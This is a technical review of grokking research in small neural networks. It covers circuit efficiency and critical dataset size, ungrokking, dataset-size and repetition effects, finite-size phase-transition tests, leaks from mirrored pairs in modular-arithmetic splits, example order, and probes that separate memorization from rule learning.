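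3. Call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. For an efficient circuit, extra confidence costs little, so the balance leaves it stronger than an inefficient one.
4. Add one example to the training set. A memorizing circuit has no answer for it and needs extra weight to store one, so its efficiency falls as the set grows. A circuit that computes the sum already gives the right answer, and its efficiency does not change.
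5. With a handful of examples, memorizing is cheaper. With very many, computing the rule is cheaper. The size at which the two cost the same is the critical dataset size.

The argument describes the end state of training. To explain why generalization is delayed, Varma and colleagues also assume that the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn. Under this assumption, the network memorizes first and later shifts to the generalizing circuit, which is more efficient.

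These ingredients are enough to produce grokking in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables. One table is correct on every input, and the other is correct only on training inputs and confidently wrong elsewhere. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the answer. When the correct table was more efficient and slower to learn, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell at once. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent, but it doesn't show that real networks, which have to build their circuits, do so in this way.

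#### Measuring the cost

To measure efficiency in real networks, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained pure memorizers on random answers, which no rule can predict. They trained pure generalizers on large parts of the addition table modulo 113, and kept only networks in which more than 95% of the size of the output scores came from the known trigonometric method for this task. They varied the training-set size, the seed and the weight decay, and compared the size of the weights at equal output scores.

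As the training set grew, memorizers needed larger weights to reach a given score, while the size generalizers needed stayed flat. Both results match step 4. However, seeds differed a great deal, and some memorizers reached a given score with smaller weights than the generalizers did, so there is no exact training set size at which generalizers become more efficient.

#### Retraining a successful network on less data

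If the theory is right, a network that already generalizes should lose that ability when training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes.

Training accuracy stayed at 100%. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the final accuracy changed sharply with subset size. Curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts, since that strength should not affect which circuit is more efficient. Similar runs on nine other tasks often showed the same loss of accuracy.

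A network that fails to generalize from a small training set may never have found the general solution, or training may not favor that solution over memorizing. An ordinary sweep cannot distinguish these explanations, but the retraining experiment can. The network starts with the general solution, and the new training set contains no unfamiliar pairs. When the network still returns to memorizing, the reason cannot be that it failed to find the general solution.

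#### Partial generalization near the critical size

When the two circuits are about equally efficient, the network might keep both and end with middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows this but doesn't require it, because training could also settle on one circuit. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking.

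Many other runs generalized partially before generalizing fully. One run on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues expect that many of the runs that ended with partial generalization would have generalized fully with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore the weaker of the two confirmations, since few runs showed it and some of those might have generalized fully with longer training.

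Judging by the long runs, the network trained on 20% of the table in the earlier sweep probably failed to generalize because training stopped too soon. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization from those 2,554 pairs in 40,000 epochs. With the same kind of network and the same main settings, Varma and colleagues got full generalization from about 1,000 fewer pairs, after roughly 450 times as many epochs.

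#### What remains of the critical size

Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of 70%, while networks that had already generalized held that level with 800 to 1,000. The size at which generalization becomes possible therefore depends on both the network's starting weights and the efficiency of the two circuits. The theory also relies on weight decay, but the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without it. Varma and colleagues speculate that ordinary gradient descent also favors efficient circuits.

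Later work by So and colleagues supports the premise that memorizing gets harder with more data. They attached random codes to training examples, and networks took longer to memorize the codes as the training set grew. Their main result is that more data slows generalization on some tasks. Circuit efficiency doesn't explain this, because the theory covers which solution a network eventually settles on, not how many updates it needs to get there.

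### A task with a fastest dataset size

So and colleagues trained transformers on Needleman–Wunsch matrices, score tables that biologists use to align two genetic sequences. The input is two strings of five letters, each letter A, C, G or T. The output is a 6 × 6 table in which every inner cell depends on three neighbours. Its value is the highest of

- the cell diagonally above plus 5 if the two letters match, or minus 4 if they don't,
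- the cell above minus 5, and
- the cell to the left minus 5.

The top-left corner is 0 and its two neighbours on the edges are −5. If both strings begin with A, the first inner cell is the highest of 5, −10 and −10, which is 5. A prediction counts as correct only if the whole table is right. The training sets contained between 200 and 100,000 of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible inputs.

With small training sets, the networks fitted the training data long before they generalized. This delay shrank as the set grew and nearly disappeared at the largest sizes. But with larger sets, the times to fit and to generalize both rose again, so the networks reached 98% validation accuracy in the fewest updates at an intermediate size. A sweep that reported only the delay would have missed this slowdown.

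Near the dataset size at which some generalization first appeared, adding examples also shortened the time to fit the training set. If the network memorized each example separately, more examples should take longer to fit. From this, So and colleagues infer that a partly learned rule already accounts for some of the training answers, leaving less to memorize.

The comparison task was multiplying two three-digit numbers, which also has a million possible inputs. More data sped up generalization at first, then made little difference, up to 500,000 examples. The number of possible inputs therefore can't explain the contrast. Multiplication itself can't explain it either, because generalization did slow down with larger training sets when the network wrote out partial products of four-digit numbers. The slowdown on alignment tables persisted in networks of three to eight layers and with batches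 of 80, 160 and 320 examples, though the training set size at which generalization was fastest shifted.

The averages leave out runs that never crossed the threshold. If those runs used the largest datasets, the true slowdown is greater than the plotted one. If they used intermediate sizes, training at those sizes looks faster than it is. The evidence is strongest for sizes where nearly every run crossed.

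### Cellular automata and easy clues

To find out why some tasks slow down, So and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. An automaton starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and computes the next row by applying one rule to every cell and its two neighbours. The network received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows, so the answer had the same length and format for every rule.

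- Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1.
- Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1.
- Rule 110 has no such symmetry and gives 1 for five of the eight possible patterns.

Networks learned Rule 110 easily, and beyond a certain dataset size, more data had no effect. They rarely generalized on Rule 150 within the budget. On Rule 90, as in the alignment task, they generalized late with small datasets and slowed down overall with large ones.

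So and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that a network can use before it knows the whole rule. They define *G*ₖ as the largest share of the uncertainty about a cell that an ideal predictor can remove by looking at no more than *k* of the three cells above it:

*G*ₖ = 1 − (smallest uncertainty left, in bits, after seeing the best *k* or fewer cells)

*G*₀ measures what one gains from the frequency of the answers alone. Rule 110 gives 1 five times out of eight, so a cell's uncertainty is about 0.954 bits and *G*₀ is 0.046. For random starting rows, the values are:

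| Rule | *G*₀ | *G*₁ | *G*₂ | *G*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two cells together determine the output of Rule 90, but neither predicts it alone. Rule 110 was easier to learn even though its output depends on all three cells. This suggests that weak predictions from few cells matter more early in training than a perfect prediction from two.

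#### Adding and removing clues

In one experiment, So and colleagues kept Rule 90 but trained only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. In a row with 14 ones, two cells differ only about 44% of the time, so 0 becomes the better guess for the output. If one neighbour is 1, the other is also 1 about 68% of the time, so a single cell now helps predict the output. Although this change made the training data less like the validation data, which consisted of ordinary random rows, networks with large training sets needed far fewer updates to reach 98% validation accuracy.

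Random sampling can create such clues by accident. In a small sample, 1s may follow a certain neighbour slightly more often than 0s do. These chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, and So and colleagues measured their decline towards zero on Rule 90. A larger sample represents the task more accurately, but it also removes a clue that might have helped the network start learning.

To test this, they built two kinds of training set with 2,000 examples each. Both contained the same target rows equally often, but in the balanced kind they chose the starting rows so that no single cell predicted the first new row. Over nine runs with each kind, networks took longer on average to reach 98% training accuracy on the balanced sets.

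The balanced sets test the explanation most directly, but balancing also changed other features of the inputs, such as how much inputs with the same answer resemble each other. The experiment also measured the time to fit the training set, while the slowdown to be explained includes the time to generalize. In addition, the accidental clues are tiny. For two unrelated coin flips, the expected chance signal is about 1/(2*N* ln 2) bits, or 0.0004 bits for 2,000 examples, while *G*₁ for Rule 110 is 0.094. Repetition may allow such a weak clue to matter, because on a fixed set the clue pushes the weights the same way in every epoch, whereas on fresh data chance correlations cancel out.

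The explanation for the slowdown in the alignment task remains a conjecture because So and colleagues have not measured such clues there. They also cite a related 2026 study of parities, *Less Data, Faster Training* by Liu, Edelman and colleagues, in which training on small datasets remained faster even after the researchers removed input biases and single-input clues. The simplest accidental clues are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

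### Fewer examples under a fixed budget

A sweep can also fix the number of updates and compare the networks' final performance. Charton and Kempe (2024) did this with far larger datasets in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*. They distinguish the training budget, which counts every example the network processes, from the data budget, which counts only distinct examples. With batches of 64, a training budget of 600 million examples is about 9.4 million updates, regardless of how many of the examples are distinct.

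One of their tasks is to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million and give the remainder after division by 67. They measured accuracy on newly generated examples. With a training budget of 600 million, the results were:

| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Mean accuracy | Runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
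| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New at every step | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The networks that received new examples throughout always answered 0, the most common remainder. Networks with 10 million examples or fewer overfitted. The mean accuracy was 59.5%, but individual runs varied widely because accuracy on this task rises in sudden steps, with the last two plateaus at 51% and 99%. Of the 25 runs with 50 million examples, 22 reached at least 50%.

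More training reduced the difference. When Charton and Kempe raised the training budget to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none of the networks with unlimited data did. As in the long runs on modular addition, the budget determines which dataset sizes appear to work.

Repetition improved performance more gradually when networks learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Charton and Kempe counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 each network predicted correctly. After about a billion training examples, including repeats, networks trained on 25 million distinct examples averaged 62 correct divisors, those trained on 100 million averaged 37, and those with unlimited data averaged 27. The best number of distinct examples grew with the length of training. After 30 million training examples, networks trained on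 1 million or 5 million distinct examples did best, but they later overfitted and networks with larger training sets overtook them.

In a third task, networks had to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. For 10 × 10 matrices, no four-layer network learned the task from unlimited data, but 4 of 30 learned it from smaller repeated sets.

#### Repetition without scarcity

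With a small data budget, networks see examples more often but still see fewer distinct ones. Charton and Kempe separated these two effects by repeating only a random part of the data and mixing it with examples used once. In one version of the multiplication task, networks saw 2.5 million examples 60 times each and another 450 million once. They reached 68% accuracy, although they saw over four times as many distinct examples as the networks with a budget of 100 million, which had barely learned anything. Accuracy was 92% when 25 million examples appeared 18 times each and another 150 million appeared once.

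The benefit therefore does not require a small overall dataset. Repeating a random subset of examples worked as well as repeating a curated one, but the networks had to see repeated and non-repeated examples in the same batches.

Charton and Kempe do not present this as grokking. They saw no delayed generalization, their training sets held millions of examples where grokking experiments use hundreds or thousands, and the effect held across optimizers. Together with the alignment sweep, their results show that repetition can shorten or end a plateau unrelated to overfitting. On modular addition, however, scarce data lengthens the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. Whether repetition speeds up or slows down generalization depends on whether the bottleneck is the plateau or this delay.

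### Testing for a phase transition

Many papers describe grokking as a phase transition, like freezing or boiling. A steep curve is weak evidence for this, since a smooth change can also look steep. Physicists distinguish the two by studying systems of increasing size. A true transition looks rounded in a small system, but as the system grows it sharpens without limit and its location settles at a fixed value, while a smooth crossover stays rounded.

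Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to addition modulo a prime *p*. They treated *p* as the system size and the training share *f* as the quantity that drives the transition, as temperature does in a physical system. They kept the architecture and training settings the same for all primes. Their first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training shares and 50 seeds per combination, or 6,500 runs for addition alone. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven shares between 36% and 46%.

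The test also needs a number that describes the state of the network. Bi and colleagues measured how far the network's internal vectors for held-out inputs concentrate in a few directions. They computed the variance along each principal direction and took

*m* = log (variance in the five largest directions / variance in all the others)

averaged over the end of training. Three observations could then have counted against a transition.

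The change in *m* might not have sharpened with larger primes, but it did. The curves for different primes might also have had no common transition point. To locate one, Bi and colleagues used a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard quantity in physics that summarizes the distribution of *m* across seeds:

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over seeds. At a transition, curves of *U* for different sizes should cross at the same value of *f*. They crossed near 39% in the first sweep and near 42% in the second, where the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

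Lastly, Bi and colleagues tested whether the variation between seeds levelled off as *p* grew. Near a true transition, small differences between runs lead to very different outcomes, and the peak variation keeps growing with size. They fitted the peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off, then compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 normally count as strong evidence.

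These results favour a transition over the particular smooth curve tested, but they do not exclude other smooth curves. The second comparison used only six primes, the largest less than eight times the smallest, and attempts to estimate the exponents of the transition gave inconsistent values. The kind of transition is also unclear. In the second sweep, *U* became negative for the largest primes, which suggests an abrupt transition like boiling, where two states coexist. But in that case the seeds should have split into two groups, and they did not.

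The common boundary near 40% is hard to reconcile with the earlier runs of Nanda and colleagues, in which networks generalized immediately from 20% of the pairs for modulus 401. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in architecture, batch size and what they measure. The fixed budget of 40,000 updates may also matter, because it repeats each pair far less often for larger moduli. With batches of 512 and a 40% share, each pair repeats about 18,000 times for modulus 53 but only about 325 times for modulus 397. A longer budget might therefore move the boundary.

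Bi and colleagues mapped the outcomes for modulus 113 and found that the range of training fractions that leads to grokking shifts with weight decay. Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size should not depend on weight decay. Both can be right if weak weight decay only delays generalization until after the run ends, since a run of fixed length cannot show whether the network would have generalized later.

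Bi and colleagues tested the boundary between the final states of networks trained on different shares of the table. This boundary is separate from the late jump in accuracy within a single run, which could be gradual or abrupt on either side of the boundary. For a given modulus and share, the runs for all 50 seeds used the same random selection of training pairs, so their results vary only because of the initial weights and the order of the batches.

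## Choosing which examples are held out

Bi and colleagues' results might have varied more if they had drawn new training pairs for each seed, because the selection changes both what the network learns from and what the test measures. Some test items may also be easy to answer without learning the rule.

### What a random split leaves unbalanced

A random split gives every pair the same chance of entering the training set, so the training and test sets match on average over many splits, but they differ in a single split of a small table. In addition modulo 113, each number is the first input in 113 pairs. If 30% of all pairs are used for training, the training set contains about 34 of those 113, with a standard deviation of about 5.

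The test set contains every pair left out of training, so a number that is too rare in training is too common in testing. For example, a number that is the first input in 25 training pairs is also the first input in 88 test pairs, which is 0.65% of the training set but 0.98% of the test set. The same applies to the answers, since each of the 113 possible sums also occurs in 113 pairs. Like the accidental clues in cellular automata, these imbalances shrink in relative terms as the training set grows.

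### Mirrored pairs

Addition gives the same answer in either order. If the training set contains 3 + 5 and the test set contains 5 + 3, a network that has stored the answer 8 for the unordered pair {3, 5} gets the test item right without having learned to add.

In the table for modulus 113, the 113 pairs on the diagonal, such as 4 + 4, have no mirror image. For any other held-out pair, the mirror is one of the 12,768 remaining pairs, about 3,830 of which are in the training set. The network has therefore trained on the mirrors of about 30% of the test pairs, or about 2,660 of roughly 8,940. A network that perfectly memorizes unordered pairs and guesses the rest scores about 30% on the test set. The share of mirrored test pairs always roughly equals the training share, so with a 50% split it is about half.

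Networks do not automatically treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) compares a network's predictions for the two orders. Under standard training, the network did not respect the symmetry, even on its training data, until it grokked. Experiments should therefore measure how much a network gains from mirrored pairs.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for modulus 113. When the networks first fitted the whole training set, they got 28% (the median over runs) of the test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set right, and 0.06% of the others. Since mirrored pairs make up a fifth of the test set, they accounted for almost all of the overall test accuracy, which was between 5% and 6%. That exceeds the threshold that *Two Speeds of Learning*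 uses for the onset of grokking, which is 5% of maximum accuracy.

When the networks were trained on 33% of the table for modulus 61, the gain was close to the theoretical maximum. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of the mirrored pairs right by update 520. Overall test accuracy was 27–34% soon afterwards, but accuracy on the other test pairs typically didn't reach 10% until around update 1,800. These networks were trained with an unusual optimizer that moves most weights a fixed distance at every update, so the figures may differ under AdamW.

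The architecture can guarantee that a model that fits a training pair also gets its mirror image right. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the table for modulus 97 and compares transformers with MLPs. The MLPs add the embeddings of the two numbers before processing them, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same input. An MLP that fits its training set must therefore also get right the fifth of the test pairs whose mirror images are in that set. The transformers receive the numbers as a sequence, so fitting a pair doesn't guarantee the right answer on its mirror image. This means early test accuracy isn't comparable between the two architectures.

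In the running example, mirrored pairs can raise test accuracy to about 30%, but they do not explain the late rise to nearly 100%, which requires correct answers on pairs whose mirrors are also absent from the training set. Power and colleagues' division run avoids this problem because swapping the two numbers generally changes the answer.

### Splitting by unordered pair

The remedy is to put both orders of a pair, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the train/test split. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this for modulus 61 by picking pairs at random and adding both orders of each to the training set until it reached its target size.

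This split also reduces the number of different sums in a training set of a given size, counting a + b and b + a as one sum. A random 33% of the table contains 1,227 ordered pairs, which cover about 1,030 different sums. A training set of the same size from the mirror-free split covers only 622. In the one run with that set, the network did not generalize within 15,000 updates.

When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan raised the mirror-free share to 55%, the training set covered about 1,040 unordered pairs, and nine of ten runs met their criteria for success. Accuracy on test pairs without a mirror in training reached 10% after about 1,900 updates, nearly the same as with the random 33% split, and 90% after 7,600 updates, compared with 5,400 for the random split. They infer that the number of distinct unordered pairs in training determines when accuracy starts to rise. A comparison between the two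 kinds of split should therefore match that number, so that the effect of removing a leak can be separated from the effect of having less data.

Another option is to keep the random split and score the mirrored test pairs separately, which leaves training unchanged. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this in their main transformer experiments. With the random 33% split for modulus 61, all ten runs met the criteria on the pairs without mirrors, but five failed on the full test set because mirrored pairs had raised its accuracy before the period under study began.

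In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, Salah and Yevick (2024) removed mirrored duplicates from the whole table by keeping only pairs whose second number is at least as large as the first. On addition modulo 53, test accuracy peaked at 85% when half of the remaining pairs were used for training. The network generalized when 80% were used.

The filter shrinks the table from 2,809 pairs to 1,431, so Salah and Yevick also tried modulus 75, which gives 2,850 pairs after filtering. Test accuracy was much higher than 85% but still short of 100%. The filter also makes some numbers much rarer than others as first inputs. For modulus 53, the number 0 is the first input in 53 pairs, while 52 is the first input in only one. Their network has separate input weights for the two positions, so it has almost no data for learning how to handle 52 as the first input. This imbalance,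 like the absence of mirrors, could therefore have lowered the score.

A rule-based split can remove the leak from mirrored pairs or extend it to every test pair whose two numbers differ. For one of their proofs, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan put a pair in the training set if *b* − *a* is a nonzero square modulo *p*. Each number and each answer then occurs equally often in training. Swapping the two numbers negates *b* − *a*. If *p* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 113 does, the negative of a square is also a square, so a pair and its mirror are always in the same set. If the remainder is 3, as for 103, the mirror of every off-diagonal test pair is in the training set.

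Other recent studies still split ordered pairs at random. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* trains on a random half of the table for modulus 97. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a "disjoint-pair" split to prevent the network from memorizing pairs. But this split randomly assigns 4,704 of the 9,409 ordered pairs to training and the other 4,705 to testing, so about half of the off-diagonal test pairs should have a mirror in training.

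### Thinning part of the training data

Carvalho and colleagues deliberately created larger mismatches. They argue that the real cause of grokking on small datasets is a shift in distribution, which occurs because a small sample tends to represent parts of the data badly.

Their first dataset has four classes, each made of two subclasses. Every subclass is a cloud of random points in 117 dimensions, and the centres of all eight clouds are equally far from one another. The network has to name the class. To create a shift, the researchers keep *D* training examples in total and thin *m* of the subclasses by a factor *f*, leaving *n* subclasses unthinned:

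- examples per unthinned subclass = *D* / (*fm* + *n*), rounded down
- examples per thinned subclass = *fD* / (*fm* + *n*), rounded up

In their worked case, they keep 2,000 of 4,000 examples and thin one subclass in each class with *f* = 0.2. The denominator is 0.2 × 4 + 4 = 4.8, so there are 416 examples in each unthinned subclass and 84 in each thinned one. The thinned subclasses supply 17% of the training examples, compared with half in a balanced set.

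Removing a subclass entirely (*f* = 0) left test accuracy on a plateau. The geometry suggests this result, since an unseen cloud is no closer to its own class than to the others. When the researchers kept the total the same but set *f* to 0.2, the network generalized late, and even *f* = 0.01 was enough for this to happen. Their explanation is that so few examples hardly affect the training score, but weight decay later leads the network to a simpler solution that also covers the rare subclass.

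In the second dataset, which Carvalho and colleagues call equivariant, each of the four classes has ten subclasses that lie close together and far from the other classes. The network generalized late even when some subclasses were completely missing from the training data, presumably because it could classify them by their closeness to other subclasses in the same class. With *f* = 0.2, however, test accuracy was already very high when the supposed grokking began. That fits poorly with the researchers' own definition, which requires test accuracy to start far below its final level.

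Carvalho and colleagues also describe a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They planned to cluster the examples of each digit using the internal representations of a trained image network, then sample the clusters unevenly. The 2025 paper says that these experiments support its conclusion but reports no results from them.

### Shift or scarcity

Thinning a subclass makes it both under-represented and scarce, so these experiments don't separate the two effects. Carvalho and colleagues cite grokking with 4,000 and 5,000 training examples (*f* = 0.01 and 0.05) as evidence that small data is not the cause. But if they again thinned one subclass per class, the network still had only 10 to 60 examples of each subclass it was slow to learn, fewer than the 84 in the worked case.

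A better control would keep *f* at 0.2 while increasing the total number of examples. With 20,000 examples, each thinned subclass would have about 830, but the shift would be the same. If the delay disappeared, scarcity would be the better explanation. Their runs without thinning offer some support for this, since according to the text, grokking diminishes with more examples and exists only in very small samples. But this conflicts with a figure caption in the same paper, according to which grokking occurs at every size and only becomes weaker.

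Every run also started from weights enlarged eightfold, a known way to induce grokking. The experiments therefore show that a rare subclass can produce late generalization in networks already prone to it, but not that a shift is enough by itself.

Carvalho and colleagues did not test modular arithmetic, and it is also unclear how their claim applies to it. If the subclasses are the numbers in first position, the typical imbalance in a random 30% split for modulus 113 is about 14%, far milder than a fivefold thinning. Some other feature will always differ more between the training and held-out sets, because no pair is in both, so the claim is testable only if the researcher names the subclasses beforehand. One could then train on two sets of equal size, one drawn at random and one in which every number and every answer occurs equally often. If both gave the same delay, imbalance in those frequencies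 could not be the cause.

Theoretical work suggests that a shift between training and test data is only one of several possible causes of delayed generalization. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) proves that a single training run can generalize under one test distribution and fail under another. It also proves that an arbitrarily long delay can arise because a network learns some components of the data much faster than others. In Gning and Dohmatob's statistical model, whether and when grokking occurs depends on the initial weights, signal strength, regularization and the ratio of examples to dimensions.

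### The same examples in a different order

The order of the training examples can vary even when the split is fixed. Most training programs reshuffle them every epoch. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) compared reshuffling with three fixed orders on addition modulo 9,973. All four runs used the same 300,000 training pairs (about 0.3% of the addition table), initial weights, optimizer and batch size (256).

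| Order of the examples | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | Training set memorized, 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | Chance level on both training and test pairs |

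LeDoux writes that the sorted run had no memorization phase and that order entirely explains the delay in this experiment. The paper's accuracy figures do not support the first claim. In the sorted run, training accuracy reached 90% around epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. The run with one repeated random order had a similar gap. LeDoux replies that a wave frequency belonging to the final solution already dominated the embeddings by epoch 3, so the network was building the general solution from the start. But a network can memorize examples while it builds a general solution.

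The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that each update changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed. If batch *A* comes before batch *B*, and η is the learning rate, the gradient for *B* under plain gradient descent is approximately

∇*L*_B(*w*) − η *H*_B ∇*L*_A(*w*)

where *H*_B is a matrix that describes how the gradient for *B* changes as the weights move. The second term depends on which batch came before. With reshuffling, its effects largely cancel over many epochs, but with a fixed order they can add up. LeDoux estimates that effects of order account for 83–89% of the size of each epoch's average gradient. This share was similar in all four runs, including the two that failed, so its size alone can't explain the outcomes.

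Changing the order also changed which examples share a batch. In the sorted run, a batch covers about nine values of the first number, mostly spaced 99 apart. The frequency that emerged was 101, a wave that completes 101 cycles between 0 and 9,973. A step of 99 advances this wave by 101 × 99 / 9,973, or about 1.003 cycles, so the first numbers in a batch fall at almost the same point of the wave. The makeup of the batches could therefore bias training toward this frequency, whatever order they come in. The repeated random order also keeps the same 256 examples together in every epoch. One could separate the effect of batch makeup from that of order by keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their sequence.

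The reshuffled run may also illustrate the mirror leak. Its test accuracy of 0.30% is about 30 times chance and matches the share of test pairs whose mirror is in the training set. A network that had memorized unordered pairs and learned nothing about addition would get almost exactly this score.

LeDoux ran the two successful orders with six seeds each. Eleven of these twelve runs generalized within 700 epochs, and the other, a sorted run, stalled at 20–25%. LeDoux ran the reshuffled order with only one seed, so the contrast at this modulus depends on that single failed run. LeDoux published the code and data and estimates that the main results take less than 36 hours to reproduce on one GPU.

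The effect of example order was much smaller on a table of the usual size. With 2,500 training pairs for modulus 97 and five seeds per order, networks generalized whether the order was fixed or reshuffled. Fixed orders shortened training by 9% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 23–32% with a weight decay of 0.01. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked in full-batch training, where examples have no order within an epoch. LeDoux accepts that grokking occurs in such settings and does not propose order as a universal explanation.

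## Measuring memorization and rule learning separately

Memorization and rule learning both raise training accuracy, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fit in LeDoux's sorted run. Test accuracy can't show this either, because it stays low if a partly learned rule is still too weak to outweigh memorized answers, and high test accuracy doesn't show how much the network has memorized.

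Researchers have measured memorization and rule learning separately by adding a target that follows no rule, by giving some training examples false labels, and by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss again.

### Adding a target that no rule predicts

In their alignment task, So and colleagues appended four random bits to each target. They drew each suffix once and kept it fixed throughout training, so the network had to produce the 6 × 6 score table followed by its suffix, such as 0110. The table follows from the two input strings, but the suffix is unrelated to them, so a network can only learn it example by example.

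They then tracked accuracy on the training tables (*A*_T), the random suffixes in the training set (*A*_R), and the validation tables (*A*_V). The gap *G* = *A*_T − *A*_R is how much more accurate the network is on the part of the training target that has a rule than on the random part.

With small training sets, table and suffix accuracy rose at about the same pace while validation accuracy stayed low, as one would expect if the network was memorizing both. With larger sets, the network fitted the tables first, although a table has 36 entries and a suffix only four bits. When validation accuracy first began to rise, the gap rose with it, and the two were approximately equal:

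*A*_T ≈ *A*_V + *A*_R

On this reading, the network memorized some training tables and got others right through a partly learned rule that also worked on unseen inputs.

The sum can only approximate training accuracy early on. Suppose the rule gives the right table for a share *v* of all inputs, and the network has independently memorized a share *r* of the training examples. Training accuracy is then *v* + *r* − *vr*, because some examples fall under both. With *v* and *r* at 10%, training accuracy is 19%, close to the sum of 20%. With *v* at 90% and *r* at 50%, training accuracy is 95%, but the sum is 140%. In the experiment, too, the sum stopped matching once validation accuracy was high, because table accuracy could rise no further while suffix accuracy kept climbing.

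So and colleagues caution that suffix accuracy is not a calibrated measure of how much memorization the tables require. Storing a table and storing four bits are different tasks, and a network may do them at different speeds. The equation also does not divide the training set into memorized and computed examples, because *A*_R measures performance on a separate target. The suffix gives the network something extra to memorize, so the probe changes the training it measures.

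### Training on false labels

Memorization and rule learning produce different answers to a training example with a false label. If the training set gives 3 + 5 = 61, a network that answers 61 has memorized the example, and one that answers 8 has applied the rule.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used this design on addition modulo 97. They replaced between 0% and 90% of the training labels with random numbers and varied the training set from 10% to 90% of the addition table. Their main network was an MLP with 500 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. They trained it full-batch for 2,000 updates using AdamW and mean squared error loss.

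In their main example, the network trained on half of the table, or about 4,700 pairs, and 35% of those had random labels. The outcome depended on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Coexistence |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% | Partial inversion |
| 15 | About 65% | 100% | Full inversion |
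| 20 | Chance level | Chance level | Forgetting |

Without weight decay, the network memorized about 1,600 false labels and still added correctly on unseen pairs. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true sum even on training examples with false labels, so its training accuracy was lower than its test accuracy. With a weight decay of 20, it generalized in the same way at first, then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero. When there were too many false labels or too few training examples, networks memorized the whole training set, including the false labels, and did not generalize.

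On falsely labelled examples, Doshi and colleagues found two peaks in the networks' raw scores, one at the false label and one at the true sum. Without weight decay, the peak at the false label was higher. The two peaks were similar at a weight decay of 5, and at 15 the peak at the false label was much lower. An example can therefore count as memorized when measured by accuracy, even though the network has also computed the true sum.

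The named outcomes are less reliable when few labels are false. A run counts as coexistence if test and training accuracy are both at least 90%. If 5% of the training labels are false, a network that gives the correct answer on every example has 95% training accuracy, so it counts as coexistence without having memorized any false labels. The criteria for coexistence and full inversion overlap whenever fewer than 15% of the labels are false, so it is safer to measure memorization by accuracy on the false labels alone.

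#### Removing neurons

For this network, the general solution has a known mathematical form in which each neuron's weights follow a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues measured how wave-like a neuron is with the inverse participation ratio. For a list of weights whose Fourier transform has components *û*_j, it is

IPR = Σ |*û*_j|⁴ / (Σ |*û*_j|²)²

The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The ratio is high if a few frequencies make up nearly all of the list and falls to 1/97 if all frequencies contribute equally. Each neuron's score is the average of this ratio over its two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

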